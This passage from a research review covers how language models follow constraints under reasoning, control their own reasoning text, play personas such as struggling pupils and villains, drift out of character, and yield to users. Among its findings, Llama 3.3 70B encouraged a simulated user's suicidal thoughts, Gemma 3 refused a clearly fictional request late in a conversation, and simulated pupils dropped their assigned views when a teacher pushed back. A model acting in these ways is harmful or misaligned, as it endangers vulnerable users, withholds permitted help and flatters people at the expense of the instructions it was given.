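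In another experiment, the researchers gave that small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, which pushed the model towards shorter reasoning.

| Maximum response in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
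| About 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
| About 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| About 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

Fu and colleagues describe both compliance scores as falling consistently. Soft accuracy does, but hard accuracy rises slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and even the gap between the shortest and longest limits is only about 1.9 standard errors. The direction is plausible, but the effect is small. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens also brought no gain in maths.

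The distance between the constraint and the answer is a more likely cause. To test this, the researchers let a model finish reasoning, added "Wait", and repeated the constraint just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. About 65 more responses complied and 26 fewer were correct.

When reminded of the constraints, Qwen3-32B could meet many that it had been breaking. The test doesn't show whether distance from the constraint was the problem, because repetition also adds emphasis. Repeating the constraint at the start of the prompt would have separated the two effects. The reminder helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B much less. Its soft accuracy rose by less than a point, while its correct answers fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

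### Attention to the constraint

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose prompts combine several constraints. They found that asking for step-by-step reasoning generally lowered compliance, and looked for a cause inside the model. On IFEval, compliance fell from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 85.6% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, but by only 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

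Some of these failures come from the scoring. When asked for an Italian haiku without commas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one that met every requirement. The response failed because the reasoning above the poem contained commas.

To explain the remaining failures, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They averaged the weight that the answer's tokens gave to the words stating the constraint, across all of the model's layers, and compared runs with and without reasoning:

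Attention drop = attention to the constraint without reasoning − attention with reasoning

Attention to the prompt usually dropped, and it dropped more on prompts where reasoning had made compliance worse. Some drop is expected because attention weights add up to one, so a few hundred words of reasoning will take some of the weight that the prompt would otherwise get. The larger drop where compliance got worse is more informative, but it comes from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether restoring the attention would restore compliance. They also found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance, which counts against a simple explanation based on distance from the prompt.

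Their most reliable remedy was to use reasoning only when it was likely to help. For each model, they trained a separate classifier to predict from the instruction whether reasoning would improve compliance. This raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it scored without reasoning. Selective reasoning also scored lower than no reasoning in the other three Llama models. These comparisons are approximate, because the classifier's results come from only the half of the prompts it wasn't trained on. Selective reasoning may still be worthwhile when a prompt combines a hard task with a constraint, since the model would do worse on the task with reasoning switched off.

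### The same model with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* gives a cleaner test because it uses Qwen3 models, whose thinking can be turned on or off without changing the weights or the task prompt. The scoring program scores only the final answer. The table shows strict IFEval scores and the share of prompts that changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail when thinking was turned on.

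| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 14 | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 32 | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |

None of these average losses is convincing on its own. In the smallest model, which lost the most, 64 prompts went from pass to fail and 45 went from fail to pass, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. All five models did worse, but they were tested on the same prompts and share much of their training, so their results aren't independent. Three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points with thinking on, and the fourth didn't change.

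Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched outcome in the Qwen3 models, a much larger change than the averages show. We can't conclude much from that share alone, because the earlier experiments with reworded prompts showed that almost any change causes some switching. But the constraints that switched form a pattern.

Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on *planning* constraints, the study's term for those that apply to the whole response, such as a total word count, the frequency of a letter, or a required number of placeholders. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on *precision* constraints, which one stray character can break, such as a ban on commas, text entirely in capitals, or an exact closing phrase. The author defined the two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a difference between them in Qwen3 is unsurprising. The Hunyuan results are a better test because they played no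 part in the grouping. All four Hunyuan models showed the same split, gaining 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and losing 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision.

Longer answers seem to explain much of the precision loss. Thinking hardly changed the length of the typical answer, but it made some answers much longer, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar word counts, the loss was about 2 points, compared with 8.5 overall. This comparison leaves out the pairs whose lengths differed most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

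Forgetting the constraint doesn't explain the failures very well, since a model can evidently discuss a word count at length and still miss it. A separate program scored how closely each reasoning text related to the constraint. For planning constraints, that score hardly predicted whether the answer would comply. It was highest on average in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a fail.

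The study also copied internal activations from a successful run into a failed one, using only those from when the model was reading the prompt. In 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one such change repaired the failure. This suggests that what a model needs to meet a precision constraint is often present before it starts reasoning, whereas planning depends more on the reasoning itself. But the result is only a hint about the mechanism, because each failure had dozens of chances to be repaired, one for each component tested, and the copying went in opposite directions for the two groups.

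On this evidence, a user who wants exactly 300 words is probably better off leaving thinking on, while one who wants no commas might do better with it off. Thinking also helped Qwen3 on Inverse IFEval, where the constraints go against assistants' usual habits.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes want to control the reasoning as well as the answer, for instance to read it in their own language or limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 maths and science questions, each with an instruction about the reasoning. The reasoning had to be in a particular language, below a word limit, in JSON, in capitals or free of commas, or had to end with a set disclaimer.

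The models followed these instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning texts on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the main response. The best model, a Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, reached 25.0% in the reasoning and 78.7% in the response.

Even the low scores include some accidental compliance. Of the 52 prompts about language, 14 ask for English, which a model may well have used anyway. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, stays under the word limits on a fifth of questions without any instruction. If that model always reasoned in English and ignored every instruction, it would still score about 8%.

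The models followed some instructions much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but all six models scored zero when asked to reason in capitals or in JSON. The models can evidently control some features of their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the failures come from reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and gives little weight to the text leading up to it. This explanation fits the results, though they didn't compare models before and after such training.

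All six models also complied less on harder sets of questions. Each model's correlation is based on only five sets, so its exact size means little. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but part of this gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own reasoning texts, which they had rewritten to follow the instructions. The model's compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 0.77 to 0.73, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Training on a further 715 examples raised compliance to 0.44 and lowered accuracy to 0.68. This looks like another trade-off between reasoning and control, but the training method could equally explain it.

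### Correcting only the first mistake

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of that drawback. It trains the model only on the few tokens where its own reasoning went wrong. Training on a whole rewritten text makes a model imitate every incidental choice in it, including many unrelated to the instruction.

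Suppose the instruction is to reason in Chinese and the model starts in English. An *editor*, which is either a short program or GPT-5, finds the first violation and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model then continues from the corrected text. If it returns to English, the editor steps in again, and this repeats until the whole response complies. Training then raises the probability of the corrected tokens:

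Loss = average of −log(probability of each corrected token, given the text before it)

Another penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour in the text between corrections. The researchers tried this method with a fixed set of corrections and with new corrections collected as the model improved. They compared both versions with three other kinds of training on Qwen3-32B. The maths column shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems given without any instruction about reasoning.

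| Training | ReasonIF | Unfamiliar instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own corrected reasoning in full | 40.3% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's full responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Minimal edits, fixed set | 87% | 68.4% | 57% |
| Minimal edits, updated during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

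Updated edits raised compliance from 13% to 97% and lowered the maths score by about 2 points, which is no more than the variation between training runs. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model can therefore be highly controllable and remain good at maths. Imitating GPT-5 gave nearly as much control but lowered the maths score by 18 points, so the large loss came from the training method rather than from control itself.

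The model trained on updated edits followed only 34% of unfamiliar instructions, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one, which means much of its improvement was specific to the six kinds of instruction it was trained on. It also kept its maths ability, but the maths test left out the instructions, so it didn't measure whether the model can solve an olympiad problem while reasoning in capitals.

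Yakovleva and colleagues also used the method to teach a reasoning procedure that should help with ordinary constraints. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the constraint and revises it if necessary. On prompts with one constraint of a type it had practised, IFEval compliance rose from 85% to 96%. On other types it went from 93% to 91%, a difference that could be chance. The model was weak at noticing its mistakes. It flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint, although 62% of those revisions worked. This may be why ordinary thinking does so little to help a model obey a ban on commas, even though it gives the model room to check its work.

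### Size and training can push in opposite directions

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that control over the reasoning text was higher in larger models and lower after more reinforcement learning. Larger models and models with more reasoning training both tend to be better at hard problems, so greater capability alone doesn't explain the loss of control.

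That result is hard to explain if capability is a single quantity, but easier if size and training have different effects. A larger model has more capacity to keep track of an instruction while it works on a problem. Reinforcement learning for correct answers strengthens whatever reasoning leads to them, and if the training problems include no instructions about style, the reward does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to follow such instructions. MathIF shows the same difference between the effects of size and training for final answers.

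Reinforcement learning can improve control as well as reduce it. When Yakovleva and colleagues rewarded compliance instead of correct answers, Qwen3-32B's score on ReasonIF rose from 13% to 64%. The effect depends on what the training rewards, as the post-training explanation predicts. Some developers now try to improve instruction following and reasoning together. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, designed a reinforcement-learning curriculum for this purpose in *PARIF*.

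## Playing a character: limited knowledge, bad intentions and long conversations

Some personas, like the small child who shouldn't have known the melting point of iron, require a model to get things wrong that it could easily get right. Much of the evidence on competence leakage comes from education, where researchers want simulated pupils for testing exam questions or training teachers.

### Simulated fifth-graders

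Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, make the most direct claim that stronger models are worse at this. They had results from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 who had answered questions about short texts. They gave six models the same questions, one at a time, and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would. The prompt added that the student might not always answer correctly.

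Half of the real pupils were the target for the models. Comparing them with the other half showed how much two groups of real pupils differ.

| Group | Average score | Divergence from the target pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Target pupils | 0.687 | – |
| Other real pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.966 | 0.679 |
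| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

The last column is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares the whole spread of scores instead of only the average. Suppose you pick a pupil at random from an equal mix of real and simulated pupils and see only that pupil's score. The divergence measures how much the score helps you, on average, to tell which group the pupil came from. On the usual scale, 0 means the score doesn't help at all and 1 means it always identifies the group. If half of the real pupils scored high and half low, while every simulated pupil scored high, the divergence would be about 0.31.

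Random guessing came closer to the real pupils' scores than any model did. Its average was further off, but its scores varied, while nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to the maximum.

Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes the simulation less faithful. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash were furthest from the pupils, but all six models scored 27 to 30 points too high, so the differences between them are tiny compared with the error they share. The divergences add little independent evidence, because they rank the six models in exactly the same order as the averages do.

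Balog and Bakken also don't give the models' scores without the persona. If GPT-4o-mini normally gets 96% of these questions right and Gemini-3.7-Flash gets 98%, the gap between them reflects reading ability rather than compliance.

### Did the models have a clear target?

The prompt is also vaguer than it looks, because it doesn't specify how often the model should answer wrongly. If 75% of pupils get a true-or-false question right, a typical pupil's most likely answer is the correct one, so a model that always gives the most likely answer will get every such question right. To reproduce the answers of a real class, it would have to answer wrongly a quarter of the time.

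Balog and Bakken gave two of the models a more explicit prompt, which described a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. The prompt cut the gap between Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's average and the real pupils' from 28.5 points to 7.3. Llama-3.3-70B's gap hardly changed, going from 27.9 points to 27.7.

A clear target therefore made a large difference to one model and almost none to the other. The model that complied was newer and slightly better at reading, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability reduced compliance. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the test left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, which provide most of the evidence for the claim about capability.

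Even an explicit percentage is an odd instruction for a model that receives one question at a time. It has no record of its earlier answers, so it must choose for each question whether to get it wrong.

Balog and Bakken address this by limiting what the model can remember. Psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children of this age no more than that. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers the questions from those facts alone. This narrowed the gap in average scores to 3 or 4 points for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, 9 for Gemini-3.7-Flash, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for Mixtral and 13 for GPT-5.4. The two models with the smallest gaps are among the less capable ones, but the overall order doesn't follow capability.

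In a second version, the model saw the question before choosing two facts. All six models stayed 23 to 28 points above the pupils, probably because they could pick out the facts that contained the answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash improved by less than 2 points, and the other four by 3 to 5. Here greater capability may really have made the simulation worse, since a child would be less good at choosing the right facts.

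The memory limit makes simulated pupils more realistic without making the model better at following a persona, because the model has much less knowledge to hide once the text is gone. The spread of scores can also be improved without the limit. When Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched, the divergences for Llama and Flash-Lite fell to 0.10 and 0.09, almost the same as with the four-fact limit.

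However, the random errors fell on the wrong questions. The rank correlation between question difficulty for these simulated pupils and for real ones was below 0.1. With the four-fact limit, it was about 0.3. The two halves of the real pupils had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, so by this stricter measure even the improved simulation is far from a real class.

### A pupil with a particular mistake

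Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, also study competence leakage, and they found that more capable models generally leaked less. Their simulated pupils had detailed profiles. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, doesn't know how to borrow in subtraction. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever number it belongs to. For 325 − 74, he calculates:

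|3 − 0| = 3, |2 − 7| = 5, |5 − 4| = 1

So he answers 351 instead of 251. His profile also lists what he does know, such as subtraction facts up to 20, and includes an instruction for the model not to learn borrowing even if the teacher explains it.

In one example, a teacher asks how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325. The model correctly answers 295, but Raphael's method gives 315. In another, the model explains that it went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, which Raphael shouldn't know is a mistake.

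These examples show the two kinds of leakage that Xu and colleagues looked for in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. In the subtraction scenario, 67% of the departures from the profile involved knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have, compared with 55% in a science scenario and 37% in one on first-grade addition. Inappropriate awareness of a mistake, or learning from the conversation, accounted for 8% to 12%.

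To compare models, the researchers reused moments in the subtraction and science conversations when GPT-5.3-chat had leaked. They put the teacher's question to GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.5, testing GPT-5.5 both with and without high reasoning effort. Each model received the question in four ways: alone, with the earlier conversation in the system prompt, with that conversation replayed as separate turns, and after a new conversation in which the model wrote the pupil's lines itself.

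| How GPT-5.3-chat received the question | Leaked again, subtraction | Leaked again, science |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation in system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation as turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other models also leaked least when they saw only the question. A test that asks isolated questions could therefore miss much of the problem. (Simulated pupils who abandon a misconception when a teacher corrects them are a matter for the next section, on sycophancy.)

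More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on isolated questions but more in all three versions with a conversation.

The finding that more capable models leak less calls for some caution, because every case was originally one that GPT-5.3-chat had failed. Suppose two models each leak on 20 of 100 questions, but only 8 of those questions are the same. If researchers retest both models on the 20 questions the first one failed, the first may leak on all 20 and the second on only 8, even though they are equally prone to leaking.

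The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 is fairer because neither produced the original failures. If anything, the choice of cases should put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, since it is probably more similar to GPT-5.3-chat and so more likely to make the same mistakes. But the judging may favour GPT-5.5, which was one of the four judge models. People also checked about 200 responses on which at least three judges agreed, and reached the same verdict only 81% of the time.

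### Why the two results differ

Differences between the prompts may help explain the opposite conclusions about capability. Raphael's profile gives the model a procedure for imitating his ignorance, and a stronger model should be better at following a procedure, even a wrong one. The larger Qwen3.5 models were likewise better at giving reversed answers on request. "A typical fifth-grader" provides no such procedure, so the model has to work out which questions a child would miss, how often and in what way, and then answer accordingly.

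The two studies also measure different rates. Balog and Bakken used all the questions that real pupils had answered, so their averages show how often a model errs overall. Xu and colleagues used only moments of known failure, so the 90% is how often a failure recurs, not how often Raphael leaks in general. In the original subtraction conversations, 251 of 1,768 pupil utterances (about 14%) broke the profile. This probably overstates the general rate, because the researchers selected conversations that contained a failure.

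Neither study gave the same strong models both a vague persona and an explicit profile on the same questions, which would be a direct test.

An earlier study shows that weak models also ignore vague personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They told the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student, but deliberately said very little about these students. The models' accuracy typically changed by less than 1 point.

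The weak-student prompt lowered accuracy in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and test and raised it in 35, a split close enough to even to be chance. Li and colleagues call this a "curse of knowledge", in which highly capable models are too strong to fail. But Llama 2 7B scored 39.7% on the reading test with and without the prompt, and a model that misses most of the questions isn't too strong to fail. The prompt's vagueness is a more likely explanation.

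To fail realistically, a model must also be able to judge what students find hard. The researchers tested this by asking each model to rate the difficulty of the questions and comparing the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was only 0.28. They conclude that scale doesn't reliably help, and GPT-5 did score lower than GPT-4.1, at 0.34 against 0.44. However, in all five pairs of different-sized models from the same series, the larger one judged difficulty better. For example, the correlation for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.24 at 7 billion parameters to 0.35 at 32 billion. Larger models thus seem better at judging where students struggle, even though a short prompt doesn't make them use that ability.

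### Asking for a struggling student in detail

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, found the same weakness in short prompts. The model's output was identical whether they described a student, in one sentence, as above or below average at maths. They therefore wrote a detailed description of a struggling student who makes careless errors, counts on their fingers and gives up easily. In the same prompt, they told the model to make realistic mistakes and label them.

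Each model answered 100 grade-school maths problems, with three runs per condition. It then reviewed each answer and revised it to fit the persona better.

| Model | Correct without persona | Correct as struggling student | Correct after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
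| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were equally good at the problems without a persona, but after revision Claude got 27% right and o1 still got 99%. So knowing the answer doesn't prevent a model from giving a wrong one. Like o1, GPT-3.5-turbo barely responded to the persona, though it was much weaker at maths.

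The two Llama models give the cleanest comparison of size. At first the smaller one complied better, giving 38% fewer correct answers than usual, compared with 13% fewer for the larger one. After revision the larger one complied better, with 46% fewer correct answers than usual, compared with 39% fewer for the smaller one. The larger model could play a weak student at least as well, but it needed a second attempt. Amplifying the system prompt had a similar effect on the Qwen models that Dong and colleagues told to play a struggling student.

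A model can follow the persona and still give a correct final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the contrast between each model's struggling and proficient students, from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). o1 averaged 2.7, even though its accuracy didn't fall when it played a struggling student. It often hesitated and made a mistake as instructed, then corrected itself. The researchers suspect that its training to reflect on mistakes carried over into the role. This fits earlier evidence that rewarding correct answers can weaken a model's control over other parts of a response.

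Compliance also broke down easily when the prompt changed. When Claude was playing a struggling student, showing it an example of such a student giving a wrong answer raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 93.3%. Adding the student's race to the prompt raised its accuracy after revision from 27% to between 88% and 91%. The increase occurred whether the student was White, African American or Hispanic, so reluctance to portray a minority student as bad at maths can't be the whole reason.

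### Separating an assistant's voice from its knowledge

Base models can help show whether competence leakage comes from assistant training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions. Each model read part of a conversation and wrote the human user's next message.

In one conversation, the user had a private list of preferences for a day out, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the real person said only that they were fine, and so did a base model playing the user. A post-trained model in the same role replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2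 for base models and 0.9 for people.

The larger base models were also closer to people in the overall range of what they wrote. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of texts are indistinguishable, they scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three sets of conversations, well above the post-trained models. The post-trained models received only a brief instruction to simulate a user, so a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the tendency to volunteer information seems to come largely from post-training.

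Kang and colleagues say that base models also struggle to "unknow" things their character shouldn't know. These models reproduce many typical human errors and false beliefs, but usually less often than people do. This is the researchers' assessment, not a result from their experiments, so it carries less weight. If it is right, post-training is the main reason a model playing a child talks like a consultant, but pretraining is part of the reason the child knows the melting point of iron.

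### Villains

Villains raise a different problem from characters who know less than the model. To play a villain, the model has to lie, scheme and put itself first, which post-training discourages. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether this makes villains harder to play. They selected 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor.

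A judge model identified everything in the performance that didn't fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the total of all the lapses, Dₘ is the worst single lapse, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose a villain speaks four times, confesses a secret for no reason (3 points) and shows some misplaced kindness (2 points). The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

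The table gives the average for all the models, followed by results for seven models that could run with reasoning on or off.

| Moral level | All models | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| 3. Egoists | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| 4. Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

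Fidelity falls as the characters become morally worse, and reasoning makes almost no difference. The formula may account for some of the fall, since it adds 0.15 for every turn, regardless of quality. An average difference of four turns would produce the whole gap between paragons and villains.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output. But most of the drop occurs between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and very little between egoists and villains. If models were mainly avoiding harm, the drop from egoists to villains should have been much larger. A general habit of being considerate and open would fit the pattern better, since selfish characters already go against it.

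The penalties for individual traits don't fully fit the safety explanation either. Negative traits had larger penalties on average (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), but loyal moral paragons averaged 3.43, about the same as manipulative villains (3.39) and more than cruel ones (3.33). Safety training doesn't teach models to avoid loyalty, so some characters must be hard to play for other reasons.

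In one scene, two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and Maeve gave away the location of a key. The model was willing to make the characters nasty but didn't make them cunning. Maeve's disclosure could be another case of an assistant volunteering too much, although a single scene isn't enough to establish that.

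General ability didn't predict how well a model played villains. Yi and colleagues list 18 models' villain scores beside their scores on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.02, essentially zero. GLM-4.6 ranked first as a villain and tenth on Arena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth as a villain and first on Arena. Stronger models were no worse at playing villains, but all 18 were leading models with similar Arena scores, so the result doesn't show how a much smaller model would do.

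The four Claude entries came 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th, which Yi and colleagues attribute to Claude's strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores partly support this. It scored 3.37 for flawed-but-good characters, the highest of any model, but only 2.56 for villains, a drop of 0.81 compared with an average drop of 0.52. However, Qwen3-Max came last, and the researchers relied on the models' reputations instead of measuring how much safety training each had received.

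### Characters that fade in long conversations

A model can also start well and gradually lose its character, which researchers call *persona drift*. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured this in seven models playing eight characters, including the vampire Lestat, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds, far longer than nearly all real ones.

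In one type of conversation, the user interviewed the character about their life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers paused each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions each time. This let them measure how the earlier conversation changed a model's answers without writing a new dialogue for every question.

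The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and faster when the user wanted practical help. The conversations used 60,000 to 110,000 tokens and every model could take at least 131,000, so running out of memory wasn't the cause. The models increasingly behaved as they did without a persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the model's ordinary ones fell by 41%.

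Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the persona description. The model's own replies may add to this, because once it has answered several requests in its normal voice, the conversation contains more examples of that voice to continue. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

Larger models kept their characters better. Three of the model families came in two sizes: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Llama-Nemotron with 8 and 49 billion. Fading decreased significantly with size in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between families and characters, though some remained even in the largest models. This is fairly clean evidence against the idea that larger models have a stronger tendency to revert to their defaults.

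Playing a character also made models worse at following other instructions. On IFBench, which tests constraints that a program can check, models generally scored lower with a persona than without one. The drop was smaller in larger models. They may have more capacity to keep track of a character and a task together, but then any remaining conflict between the two would be easier to miss in a short test.

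The fading wasn't always bad for the user. At the start, models in character were more likely than usual to answer harmful questions, and they became more careful as the persona faded. In the interviews, they became too careful. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds it refused, even though the request was clearly about fiction.

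### What the default looks like inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, teacher, ghost and pirate, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. They used a judge model to discard responses that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations from the remaining responses to get a vector for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.

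They then looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction had evaluators, consultants and similar roles at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. The ordinary assistant sat almost at the very end of this direction, next to the consultants, but nearer the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as:

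Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual character. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers used activation steering on models given roles such as lawyer and researcher, which models tend to play while still saying they are an AI. Pushing the activations away from the usual assistant character made the models more likely to take on the role completely. Pushing further often made their responses mystical and theatrical, whatever the role.

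The axis may help explain why characters fade faster when users want practical help. Lu and colleagues found that coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks kept models near the assistant end. Asking a model playing a vampire for a shortbread recipe probably moves it towards that end too. This connection is a guess, because the two studies used different models and Lu and colleagues didn't track assigned characters in this way.

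Models also tended to drift away from their default assistant character when users were in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis prevented this. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the default is too strong to leave.

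The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through its base model, they found almost the same main directions. Apparently, a model learns how characters differ from pretraining on human writing, and post-training then places it near one end of that range. The study used only one model size from each family, so it can't show whether larger models are harder to move away from that end.

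But moving away from the assistant isn't enough to produce a convincing child. In Qwen and Llama, roles such as amateur and teenager stood out most clearly along the second direction, at the opposite end from collective characters such as a hive or a swarm. A model could therefore drop the assistant's manner and play a ghost or a bard without becoming any less knowledgeable. This may be why o1 could sound like a struggling student and still get nearly every problem right.

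## Sycophancy as an explanation

A model playing a pupil can also break character because a teacher disagrees with it. The prompt tells the model to hold a mistaken view, but the teacher seems to want it to drop that view. Sycophancy would explain why the model goes along with the teacher. It could also lead a model to praise a student's essay when the system prompt forbids this, if the student writes that they spent all week on the essay and really hope it's good.

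The log-odds notation used for memorised sayings can include this. There, s was the effect of an instruction and m the strength of the model's default. Let u be the pull of whatever the user seems to want, counted as positive when it goes against the rule:

Log-odds of following the rule = s − m − u

If the user shows no sign of wanting the rule broken, u is zero and sycophancy can't explain a failure. If the user wants the rule followed, u is negative, and a sycophantic model should comply more. This is probably the usual case, since the person who bans em dashes is normally the person reading the answer. Sycophancy therefore predicts failures only when the user seems to want the rule broken. It predicts more of them in stronger models only if u grows faster with capability than s does.

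### Pupils who accept any correction

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer to a maths problem. Suppose the student thinks that 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6, because they add the tops and the bottoms separately. The teacher replies in one of three ways:

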